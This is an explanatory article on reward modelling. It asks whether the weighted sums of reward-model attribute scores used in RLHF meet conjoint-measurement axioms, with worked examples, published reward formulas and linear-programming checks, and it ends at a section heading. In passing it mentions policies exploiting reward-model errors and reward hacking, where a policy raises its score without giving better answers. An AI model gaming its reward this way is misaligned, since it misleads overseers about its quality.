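# Whether to check conjoint-measurement axioms before summing reward-model scores

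## How are attribute scores turned into one reward?

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that training can make high-scoring answers more likely. Many reward models give one answer several scores, because people judge answers on several attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and style. The output that scores an attribute, sometimes a separate model, is called a reward head. Training needs a single number, so developers multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Conjoint measurement, a theory from mathematical psychology and economics, gives the conditions, called axioms, that preferences must meet for any such sum to represent them. Whether developers should check these axioms before adding the scores depends on where the scores come from and what training does with the total.

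### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing annotators two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to those choices. Third, they sample many new answers from the language model, called the "policy" in this step, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy towards the answers that scored well.

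What connects the choices to the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where r is the reward and σ the logistic function. Equal rewards mean even chances, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model means searching for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference enters the formula, as Lambert points out, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. The size of the difference does matter, since it equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins. A Bradley–Terry reward therefore has a definite unit (log-odds) but no fixed zero.

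A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chased its score without limit would end up exploiting its mistakes. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, KL a measure of how far the policy's probabilities lie from those of the reference, and β the price of distance. The ideal policy has a closed form:

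$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with Z(x) there only to make the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solving the second equation for r and substituting it into the first turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second costs nothing exactly when π equals π*. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give the same result for a single training step, with the current policy as the reference. For any two answers it means that a lead of d in reward multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(d/β).

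Much current training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and clips the updates to limit their size.

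Real training runs follow the ideal formula only loosely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Mistral dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference when it trained its first reasoning model (*Magistral*, 2025). The formula is still a fair guide to the direction in which training pushes the policy.

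### Where the attribute scores come from

One way to get attribute scores is to ask people for ratings and fit a head to each kind. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, at the chip maker NVIDIA, had annotators rate 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three annotators to an answer. They then put a linear layer with five outputs on top of a language model and trained it to predict the ratings by least squares. The unit of such a head is a step on the annotators' five-point scale, which has no built-in tie to log-odds. For policy training the team used

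$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

and left the other two heads out. They chose these weights because they best separated the better from the worse answers on the prompts of RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

Such weights are hard to interpret. In the human ratings, correctness has a standard deviation of 1.27, while coherence has one of only 0.65 because nearly all the answers were coherent. A typical difference in correctness therefore changes the total about three and a half times as much as a typical difference in coherence, though the weight on correctness is less than twice as large. Helpfulness and correctness also correlate at 0.94, so their two terms nearly count the same thing twice. Because Wang and colleagues also use RewardBench to report the reward model's accuracy, a good result there is weak evidence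 that the weights suit other prompts.

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe a second model, ArmoRM, whose 19 heads they fitted to ratings from eight datasets. They considered fixed weights "too rigid" because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a pupil wants help with mathematics. They therefore trained a small second network that reads the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that sum to one. Most of the heads also favoured long answers, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, chosen to make the head's correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. They fitted the weighting network to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

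ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on RewardBench. A plain Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6, and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3. ArmoRM differs from the Bradley–Terry model in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from its prompt-dependent weights. For any given prompt, ArmoRM's reward is still a weighted sum.

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each attribute. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model on 106,000 prompts whose answers were individually labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Nothing in that training puts the two models' scores in a common unit. The team never had to add these scores, because it assigned every general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and used only the matching model. It did add a reward for correct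 format and, to counter the model's habit of mixing languages, a reward equal to the share of words in the target language.

The third source is a rubric, a checklist that a judge model applies to each answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, so the attributes differ from prompt to prompt. It labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and another language model then decided whether an answer met each one.

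### Adding them up

Whatever their origin, the scores usually end up in the same formula, the weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to eat yesterday's rice. Answer A reads: "Yes, if it went into the fridge within an hour. Heat it until it steams." Answer B reads: "Absolutely! Two minutes in the microwave with a splash of water and it's as soft as new." With invented scores between 0 and 1, the sum might look like this:

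| | Helpfulness (weight 0.5) | Harmlessness (weight 0.3) | Style (weight 0.2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

B wins by 0.03. Its livelier style and slightly higher helpfulness make up for the missing warning, which is called compensation. Training magnifies this small margin. With β at 0.05, a policy that initially gave the two answers equally often would ideally end up giving B about 65% of the time. Weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 would instead put A ahead by 0.77 to 0.66, and A's share would be 90%.

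The exponential in the ideal policy also turns the sum into a product, so each attribute multiplies the odds by its own factor. Under the first set of weights, B's lead of 0.5 in style multiplies B's odds by about 7.4, whether both answers are perfectly safe or both are dangerous.

For rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight, so that prompts with long and short checklists give comparable rewards:

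$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The weights are set by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Pitfall criteria are worded so that an answer earns the credit by avoiding the mistake. A rubric for the rice question might have four criteria: the answer mentions prompt cooling (Essential), says to heat the rice through (Important), gives a tip on texture (Optional) and does not suggest that reheated rice is always safe (Pitfall). Answer A meets all but the Optional criterion and gets 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. Answer B meets only the Optional criterion and gets 0.3/2.9, or 0.10.

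Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge combine the criteria. It was given all the criteria with their labels and produced one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the explicit sum in their experiments, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. The sum may lose something in how criteria combine, or the four hand-picked weights may just have been poor ones. Gunjal and colleagues say explicit weights are difficult to tune.

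### What recent models are trained on

Lu and Jiang say that the common practice is to combine objectives with static or dynamic weights. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 largely support this, and most of the weights are chosen by hand.

Mistral's reward gives 0.1 for correct format, another 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for keeping to the user's language, and subtracts up to 0.1 for length. An answer in the wrong format gets zero and is not graded further. The smaller terms can't compensate for a wrong answer, because the worst correct answer in the right format still earns 0.9 and the best wrong one earns 0.2. In effect, the sum ranks answers by correctness and uses the other terms to break ties, so whether preferences over those terms are additive hardly matters for this kind of reward.

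Other sums leave far more room for trade-offs. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training agents that write research reports, uses weights of 0.5 for the rubric score, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citations and 0.1 for use of the search tool. A report that scores 0.4 lower than another on the rubric, which covers its substance, can therefore reach the same total through format alone. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler scheme for similar work, which averages yes-or-no criteria with equal weights.

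Few of these works explain how they chose their weights. One that does is *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which is about answering questions in one language from evidence in another. It describes starting with a weight of 1 on each of three terms and then halving the one for answering in the right language, because that term could dominate early training and reduce the use of evidence. The paper also aims to keep the terms "on comparable scales", and notes that all three lie between 0 and 1. But a shared range fixes only the end points, and does not make a step from 0.4 to 0.5 in one term worth the same as that step in another.

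The largest sum among these reports, in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), has 34 components and rewards the transcription of document pages. Each component is a weighted score or a weighted penalty. The developers add the components within 16 panels, then combine the panels with a second set of weights. The one exception to plain addition is a length gate that multiplies some of the content scores. For outputs that are too short, the developers rely on the gate alone, because a subtracted penalty could give an empty page a higher reward than half a page of correct text.

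Fewer methods use learned weights that adapt to the prompt, as ArmoRM does. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generator to read an emotional-support dialogue and write a rubric with a weight for each dimension of support. The generator learns partly from comparisons between responses and partly from a check that the most frequent strategy in the preferred response gets the highest weight. This check covers only the order of the weights, so their exact sizes, which also affect a weighted sum, get no direct supervision.

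NVIDIA moved away from separate attribute scores and later returned to averaging over criteria. After HelpSteer2, it turned to generative reward models, which write out their reasoning about the answers before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the change by citing better generalisation and a lower risk of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers. The model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives each of two answers a helpfulness score and then ranks them, and the developers adjust the result for length and add a bonus for good, concise answers. By October 2026, NVIDIA had returned to an average for the chat stage described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), using the mean of the scores on each rubric instead of an overall score, although an overall score had worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. For tool use, according to *What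 RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), the reward is the share of required criteria that the model meets, minus a term for forbidden content, with a separate and harsher formula for unrequested side effects.

Much of the variety in these systems comes from using different rewards for different prompts, and those rewards are not added together. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses one kind of reward for tasks with a checkable answer and another for open-ended tasks, and the second includes a penalty for excessive length. *GLM-5* (2026) lists correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality as its dimensions, and describes a blend of fixed rules, models that predict outcomes and generative reward models. All these examples come from groups that publish their rewards, so practice elsewhere may differ.

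### What the sum takes for granted

Anyone who trains on a weighted sum assumes that an additive representation exists, meaning that each attribute can be put on a scale so that the totals rank answers in the order people prefer. No such scales exist if, for example, a lively style makes a safe answer better and a dangerous one worse, because the effect of style then depends on safety. The axioms of conjoint measurement give conditions under which such scales exist.

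The sum also assumes that the heads' scores are already on those scales, apart from an added constant and the weight. A head can rank every answer correctly on its own attribute and still violate this assumption. In the rice example, squaring the harmlessness scores leaves A safer than B, but the totals become 0.67 for A and 0.66 for B, so A wins instead of B.

Finally, a fixed set of weights has to hold for every prompt the developers use it on, from the leftover rice to an algebra proof. ArmoRM's second network relaxes this assumption but keeps the other two.

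## What must be true of preferences for a sum to represent them?

Suppose people have ranked a set of answers from worst to best, and each answer has a profile of levels without numbers, such as "very helpful, fairly harmless". The ranking does not show how much better one answer is than another, but it can be enough to determine whether any sum of scales could have produced it. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem of this kind in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved another in 1964, from axioms that need no topology. *The Conjoint Measurement Problem* (Johnston, 1966) explains why psychologists wanted such a theory. Loudness depends on both intensity and frequency. A listener can tell which of two pure tones is louder, but no instrument measures loudness itself.

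For two attributes, write a, b, c for levels of one and x, y, z for levels of the other, and write ⪰ for "at least as good as". In these symbols, an additive representation is a pair of scales, f and g, with

$$(a,x) \succeq (b,y) \iff f(a) + g(x) \ge f(b) + g(y)$$

for all pairs of profiles. The scales can assign any numbers at all to the levels. If no such scales exist, then, no amount of rescaling or reweighting will make a sum give the right order.

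A numerical score, additive or not, can represent preferences only if people can compare every pair of profiles and their comparisons are transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. The theory also treats two answers with the same profile as equally good, which fails if people care about something that none of the attributes covers. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a survey for decision analysts, warn that this setup hides the work of choosing the attributes well. The theorems are established mathematics and hold for anything that has attributes, whether tones, offices or meals, but applying them to AI answers is new.

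### Independence

Independence means that the order of two levels of one attribute stays the same whatever the common level of the others. If a detailed answer beats a brief one when both are safe, it must also beat it when both are dangerous. That is easy to violate. More detail improves a recipe, but it makes instructions for a poison worse. People might rank four such answers like this, with 4 as the best:

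| | Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 | 3 |
| Detailed | 1 | 4 |

No sum fits this table. In the "safe" column, the safety term is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves f(detailed) > f(brief). In the "dangerous" column, the same step gives the opposite, f(brief) > f(detailed). Independence is also called single cancellation, because a single term cancels in each comparison. It has to hold for each attribute separately. Here it holds for harmlessness, because the safe answer wins in both rows, but fails for detail.

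Bouyssou and Pirlot call independence "an almost universally accepted hypothesis" in their field, but stress that it is easy to find cases where it is wrong. For example, most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Many decision analysts reply that such failures come from badly chosen attributes. In the earlier example, one could replace "detail" with "detail that the user can safely use", which is better at every level of harmlessness. But this only moves the interaction from the sum into the scoring, because whoever scores the new attribute also has to judge the danger.

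When independence does hold, an answer that is at least as good as another on every attribute is also at least as good overall. Bouyssou and Pirlot cite a theorem that, for finite sets, some formula that rises with each attribute's scale will represent preferences if and only if they are complete, transitive and independent. But the formula need not be a sum, and it may be far more complicated.

### Double cancellation

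What independence leaves open is how steps on one attribute compare with steps on the other. If (a,y) is at least as good as (b,x), then going from x to y is worth at least as much as going from a to b. If (b,z) is at least as good as (c,y), then going from y to z is worth at least as much as going from b to c. If the worth of steps adds up, the whole way from x to z must be worth at least as much as the whole way from a to c. This is double cancellation:

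$$\text{if } (a,y) \succeq (b,x) \text{ and } (b,z) \succeq (c,y), \text{ then } (a,z) \succeq (c,x)$$

Any preferences with an additive representation satisfy it. The two assumptions become

$$f(a) + g(y) \ge f(b) + g(x)$$
$$f(b) + g(z) \ge f(c) + g(y)$$

Adding the two inequalities puts f(b) and g(y) on both sides. Cancelling these terms leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x), which is the conclusion.

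The following invented ranking of nine answers satisfies independence but violates double cancellation. The rows are levels of helpfulness, the columns are levels of harmlessness, and 9 marks the best answer.

| | x (risky) | y (mostly safe) | z (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (evasive) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b (adequate) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| c (thorough) | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. An evasive, mostly safe answer ranks above an adequate, risky one (3 against 2), and an adequate, safe answer ranks above a thorough, mostly safe one (8 against 7). Double cancellation then requires the evasive, safe answer to rank at least as high as the thorough, risky one, but it ranks lower (4 against 5). None of these judgements looks odd by itself, and the violation shows only when all three are compared.

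Another way to show the contradiction also works for larger grids. The cells ranked 3, 8 and 5 include exactly one from each row and one from each column, and so do the cells ranked 2, 7 and 4. Under any sum, both sets therefore have the same total, f(a) + f(b) + f(c) + g(x) + g(y) + g(z). But 3 ranks above 2, 8 above 7 and 5 above 4, so the first total would have to be larger. Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023) generalize this in *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux*, proving that no sum fits a ranking if each cell in one set ranks above its counterpart in another and each row and column appears equally often in both sets.

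### Why a 2×2 grid tests so little

A 2×2 grid, with two levels of each attribute, is the natural first experiment, but ranking its four answers can only expose a violation of independence, such as the reversal with detail. If independence holds, the answer that is better on both attributes ranks first and the one that is worse on both ranks last. A sum can then produce either order of the two mixed answers by making the step on one attribute larger than the step on the other. Of the 24 strict rankings of four answers, 8 satisfy independence, and a sum can represent all 8.

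When one of two attributes has only two levels, a strict ranking can test only independence, however many levels the other attribute has. Mallows and Vanderbei proved in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?* that every strict ranking of a grid with two rows fits a sum if its ranks rise along the rows and columns. This applies to heads with only two levels, such as one based on the "safe" and "unsafe" labels that DeepSeek used for its safety data.

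On larger grids, preferences must meet stricter conditions for a sum to represent them. Sequence *A211400* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives the number of strict rankings that a sum can represent when the order of the levels on each attribute is fixed. A standard formula, which Araujo and colleagues also use, gives the number that satisfy independence.

| Grid | Rankings that satisfy independence | Rankings that fit a sum | Share |
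|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 2×5 | 42 | 42 | 100% |
| 3×3 | 42 | 36 | 86% |
| 3×4 | 462 | 295 | 64% |
| 3×5 | 6,006 | 2,583 | 43% |
| 4×4 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 28% |

Araujo and colleagues prove that the share falls towards zero as a grid with at least three rows and three columns grows. These percentages measure how severe the test is, not how often people's preferences are additive, since people do not draw their rankings at random. On a 3×3 grid, testing for additivity adds only a modest amount to a test of independence, since six rankings out of 42 fail. Independence is already demanding at that size, because only one in 240 strict rankings of nine answers satisfies it.

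### Building the scales from trade-offs

A violation of the axioms so far rules out a sum, but satisfying them doesn't prove that one exists. Proving that requires constructing a scale for each attribute. We can measure a long rod by laying copies of a short one end to end, but since we can't combine levels of helpfulness this way, conjoint measurement uses a step on one attribute as the unit for measuring the other.

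Suppose an answer has helpfulness h₀ and harmlessness s₀, and let the step from h₀ to a somewhat higher level of helpfulness, h₁, be the unit. The first task is to find the harmlessness level s₁ at which people are indifferent between (h₀, s₁) and (h₁, s₀). Any sum that represents these preferences must make the step from s₀ to s₁ worth one unit. The next task is to find the level s₂ at which people are indifferent between (h₀, s₂) and (h₁, s₁), which makes the step from s₁ to s₂ worth one unit as well. Repeating this gives a series of equally spaced levels, called a "standard sequence". The same procedure, with the step from s₀ to s₁ as the unit, finds h₂, h₃ and so on. Each level's scale value is its place in its sequence, counting from zero.

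The profiles (h₁, s₂) and (h₂, s₁) both add up to 3, so people should be indifferent between them, a prediction their answers can refute. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that this indifference does not follow from independence or from how the levels were found. It requires double cancellation, or at least the special case in which all the comparisons are ties, which they call the Thomsen condition. In Johnston's example with tones, the same test requires all combinations of intensity and frequency on one diagonal of the grid to sound equally loud.

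The procedure needs two further assumptions to work. The first, solvability, requires levels fine enough for exact matches. If one level of helpfulness would make answer B better than answer A, and another would make it worse, with the rest of B unchanged, then some level must make the two answers equally good. Luce and Tukey originally made the stronger assumption that a match exists for every answer, so that enough helpfulness could make up for any harm, but the weaker form is sufficient. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate the difference with a firm that is choosing investments. Under the weaker form, no profit need make trading in cocaine exactly as attractive as a software project.

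The Archimedean condition rules out infinitely large differences by requiring that enough equal steps, however small, eventually pass any given level. It would fail if some harm were so grave that no number of equal steps down from a minor mistake could reach it.

Preferences that give one attribute strict priority violate solvability. Suppose the safer answer always wins, helpfulness only breaks ties, and both attributes vary continuously. Then no gain in helpfulness exactly offsets a loss of safety, and no numerical score, additive or not, can represent the preferences. Mistral's reward, in which the smaller terms only break ties between equally correct answers, avoids this problem because it treats correctness as binary.

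In Bouyssou and Pirlot's version of the representation theorem for two attributes, both attributes must matter to people and the weaker form of solvability must hold for both. An additive representation then exists if and only if the preferences are complete, transitive and independent and satisfy the Thomsen and Archimedean conditions.

A uniqueness theorem goes with it. If f and g are one pair of scales that works, every other pair has the form

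$$f' = \alpha f + \beta_1, \qquad g' = \alpha g + \beta_2, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Each scale has its own arbitrary zero, but the two share a unit. Adding 10 to the whole helpfulness scale, or doubling both scales, leaves the order of answers unchanged. Doubling only the helpfulness scale would make each step of helpfulness offset twice as much harm as before and would change the order of some answers. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common and serious mistake to set weights by asking whether one attribute is "more important" than another, because the size of the steps already reflects their relative importance.

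If a sum represents a preference order, so does a product of positive scales. The product exp(f) × exp(g) equals exp(f + g), so it ranks all answers the same way as f + g. A policy trained on the product would still generally differ from one trained on the sum.

### With three or more attributes

When at least three attributes matter, the theorem requires joint independence instead of double cancellation. Joint independence means that preferences over any group of attributes don't depend on the levels at which the others are held fixed. With two attributes, this is just plain independence, because each group contains one attribute. A third attribute makes the condition much stronger, because trade-offs between any two attributes must then not depend on the level of the third.

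Suppose answers differ in helpfulness, harmlessness and style, and that one answer is thorough but slightly risky while another is less thorough but safe. Readers may prefer the safe answer when both are written soberly, because they are likely to act on what they read, but prefer the thorough one when both are written jokingly. The direction of preference on each attribute can still stay the same, with more help and less risk always being better. Independence then holds but joint independence fails. No sum can represent these preferences, because the style term cancels when both answers share a style, so changing that style cannot change which answer has the higher sum.

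Joint independence can replace double cancellation because the third attribute provides a common scale for the other two. Let a, b and c again be levels of helpfulness and x, y and z levels of harmlessness, and suppose that (a,y) ⪰ (b,x) and (b,z) ⪰ (c,y) at every level of style. By solvability, there are two levels of style, s and t, for which going from s to t is worth exactly as much as going from x to y. People are then indifferent between (y,s) and (x,t) at any level of helpfulness.

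The first assumption means that going from x to y is worth at least as much as going from a to b. So the step in style must be worth at least that much too:

$$(a,x,t) \sim (a,y,s) \succeq (b,x,s)$$

Harmlessness is x at both ends of this chain, and by joint independence it could just as well be z. That gives the first link of a second chain:

$$(a,z,t) \succeq (b,z,s) \succeq (c,y,s) \sim (c,x,t)$$

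The middle link is the second assumption, at style s, and the last link is the match between style and harmlessness, at helpfulness c. Both ends of the chain have style t, so (a,z) ⪰ (c,x) at every level of style, which is double cancellation. If no difference in style is large enough to match the step from x to y, the proof has to split that step into smaller ones. The full theorem covers this case.

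Bouyssou and Pirlot's theorem for three or more attributes therefore requires joint independence and the Archimedean condition, again with complete and transitive preferences and the weaker form of solvability. As before, the scales are unique up to the choice of a zero for each scale and one common unit. Joint independence covers every group of attributes, and ArmoRM's 19 heads form more than half a million groups. But if the attributes have fine enough levels, one need not test every group.

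The theorems also assume that every combination of levels is possible. This requirement is less obvious and may be harder to meet, because some combinations of attributes can hardly occur in AI answers. When a user asks for working instructions for a nerve agent, no answer is both fully harmless and fully helpful, in the sense of doing what the user asked. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that results for partial sets of combinations are hard to get.

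### Finite grids and the linear program

Human ratings usually come in a few steps, such as the five levels that NVIDIA's annotators used for HelpSteer2. Such a scale rarely has a level that makes two answers exactly equal, so solvability fails and the theorems above do not apply. They still do not apply if only one attribute has fine levels. *Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component* proves that when only one of two attributes is solvable, arbitrarily long cancellation conditions may be needed to rule out every ordering that no sum fits.

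The logician Dana Scott gave the general form of these conditions in 1964. If two equally long lists of profiles contain each level of each attribute the same number of times, any sum gives both lists the same total. So the profiles in the first list cannot all be at least as good as their partners in the second, with at least one strictly better. Applied to lists of two profiles, this condition gives independence. The comparison of 3, 8 and 5 with 2, 7 and 4 used lists of three. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, complete preferences on a finite set have an additive representation if and only if they satisfy the condition for lists of every length. This version does not require solvability, and the set may leave out combinations that cannot occur.

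The drawback is the number of conditions. Conditions up to a fixed length are not enough for all finite sets, though a finite collection is enough for a grid of a given size. *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement* (Ng, 2023) gives the simplest collection for strict rankings of a 5×5 grid, which consists of 410 conditions specific to that size plus all those that carry over from smaller grids.

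Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria run into the same difficulty even if joint independence holds. Imagine a rubric with five criteria, numbered 1 to 5, whose weights are 9, 20, 29, 39 and 60. An answer that meets criteria 2 and 5 gets 80, and one that meets criteria 1, 3 and 4 gets 77. No other combination scores between them. Now suppose people rank all the combinations as these weights do, with one exception: they prefer the answer with 77 to the answer with 80. Joint independence survives, because it only restricts comparisons in which both answers agree on some criterion, and these two agree on none. But no other weights can reproduce the new ranking, because it still contains three preferences that together contradict the exception:

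- criterion 4 alone beats 1 and 3 together (39 to 38)
- criteria 2 and 3 beat 1 and 4 (49 to 48)
- criteria 1 and 5 beat 3 and 4 (69 to 68)

Adding up the three comparisons and cancelling what appears on both sides shows that 2 and 5 must beat 1, 3 and 4. Examples of this kind go back to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg in 1959. Conder and Slinko, in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture*, report that for n criteria, with n at least five, the longest list of comparisons one has to consider has between n − 1 and n + 1 entries. With a ten-criterion rubric, some contradictions may therefore appear only when someone combines nine or more comparisons.

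In practice nobody has to go through the lists. Each observed preference is a linear inequality in the unknown scale values, and each tie is an equation. Whether any numbers satisfy them all at once is a question for linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints. One version looks for the largest margin ε by which the scales can reproduce every observed strict preference:

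$$\max\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(a) + g(x) - f(b) - g(y) \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ whenever } (a,x) \succ (b,y)$$

Setting the lowest level of each attribute to 0 and making the values of the highest levels add up to 1 fixes the zeros and the unit. An additive representation of the observed preferences exists if and only if the largest ε is positive, and in that case the program has found one.

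For the 3×3 ranking above, with f(a) and g(x) set to 0, the three critical constraints are

$$g(y) - f(b) \ge \varepsilon$$
$$f(b) + g(z) - f(c) - g(y) \ge \varepsilon$$
$$f(c) - g(z) \ge \varepsilon$$

Their left-hand sides add up to zero, so 3ε can be at most zero and the program fails. If ranks 4 and 5 are swapped, so that the evasive, safe answer beats the thorough, risky one, the program succeeds. One solution, before rescaling, gives the helpfulness levels the values 0, 4 and 6 and the harmlessness levels 0, 5 and 8. Whether a sum can represent the whole grid therefore depends on a single comparison between answers with neighbouring ranks, and annotators are likely to disagree on such comparisons. When judgements are noisy, a violation counts only if a statistical test shows that it is more than chance.

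A successful program doesn't fully determine the scales. The values 0, 8 and 14 for helpfulness and 0, 12 and 19 for harmlessness also reproduce the corrected ranking. In the first solution, "adequate" lies two thirds of the way from "evasive" to "thorough", but in this one it lies only four sevenths of the way. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply because the grid has no exact matches to fix the spacing between levels. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that there are usually infinitely many solutions and that the one a solver returns has no special status. More comparisons, especially between answers that people find nearly equal, narrow the range of possible scales.

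The computation is small. The three HelpSteer2 attributes that NVIDIA added up have five levels each, which leaves 12 unknown values once each attribute's lowest level is set to zero. Even a strict ranking of all 125 profiles yields only 124 constraints, one for each pair of adjacent profiles in the ranking, since the others follow by transitivity.

When no solution exists, a variant can look for the scales that come closest. UTA (French for "additive utility"), an early example, gives each profile an error term and minimises the sum of the errors. If the minimum is zero, a sum fits. Otherwise, the scales depend on how one chose to add up the errors, and they may not be the ones that break the fewest preferences. Bouyssou and Pirlot list several possible reasons for a failure. The judgements may be unreliable, or the preferences may not be additive, in which case different attributes might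 help. For a continuous attribute, the program may also approximate the scale with too few straight segments, and it is easy to add more and run it again.

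## If an additive scale exists, can the raw scores be added?

If people's preferences pass every test in the previous section, there are attribute scales whose sum ranks answers correctly, but a reward head's output need not be on one of those scales.

If two heads score helpfulness and harmlessness with positive numbers, and an answer's true value is the product of the two scores, the axioms hold because logarithms turn the product into a sum.

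Adding the raw scores still gives the wrong order:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided answer | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Balanced answer | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2.77 |

Weighting the heads differently doesn't help, because the balanced answer (4,4) should beat both lopsided answers, (9,1) and (1,9). A weighted sum puts (4,4) above (9,1) only if 3w₂ > 5w₁, and above (1,9) only if 3w₁ > 5w₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 3(w₁ + w₂) > 5(w₁ + w₂), which no positive weights satisfy. The scores have to be rescaled before they are added, in this case by taking the logarithm of each one.

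### Interactions that depend on the scale

The product contains an interaction, because an extra point of helpfulness adds 1 to the value of an answer with a harmlessness of 1 but adds 4 if the harmlessness is 4. On the logarithmic scale the interaction disappears. Psychologists call such interactions removable, a term that goes back to a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus, who drew on Luce and Tukey's theory. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the idea with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both changes add 10 km/h to the speed, but their effect on travel time depends on the starting speed.

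An increasing transformation can change the gaps between values but not their order, so it can't remove an interaction that crosses over, such as the one in which extra detail improves a recipe but makes instructions for a poison worse. In a 2×2 design, such a transformation can remove any interaction that doesn't cross over. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* applies the same rule to interactions in general, but on larger grids the rule works only if an additive representation exists. In the previous section's 3×3 example, the ranks rise along every row and column, so nothing crosses over, yet no sum of row and column values fits them.

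A regression of people's overall ratings on attribute scores can therefore show an interaction that would disappear if the ratings were put on another scale, or show none when the value underlying the ratings has one. Wagenmakers and colleagues found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of this problem 33 years after Loftus's article.

The product example also works only when scores are positive. If harmlessness is 0, answers with helpfulness scores of 9 and 4 both get a product of 0, although the more helpful answer scores higher at every other level of harmlessness. This turns a strict preference into a tie, which violates independence. No increasing transformation can break the tie, because equal values stay equal. Mistral's reward creates such ties by design, since an answer in the wrong format gets zero whether or not it is correct. Negative scores cause a worse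 problem, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order.

Multiplying reward scores is a problem because the ranking can depend on where zero is, and a Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed zero. Adding 10 to both scores for each answer in the table doesn't change what either head predicts, but the lopsided answer then has the higher product, 209 to 196. An advantage of adding is that such shifts don't change which answer has the higher sum.

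### Training uses the size of differences

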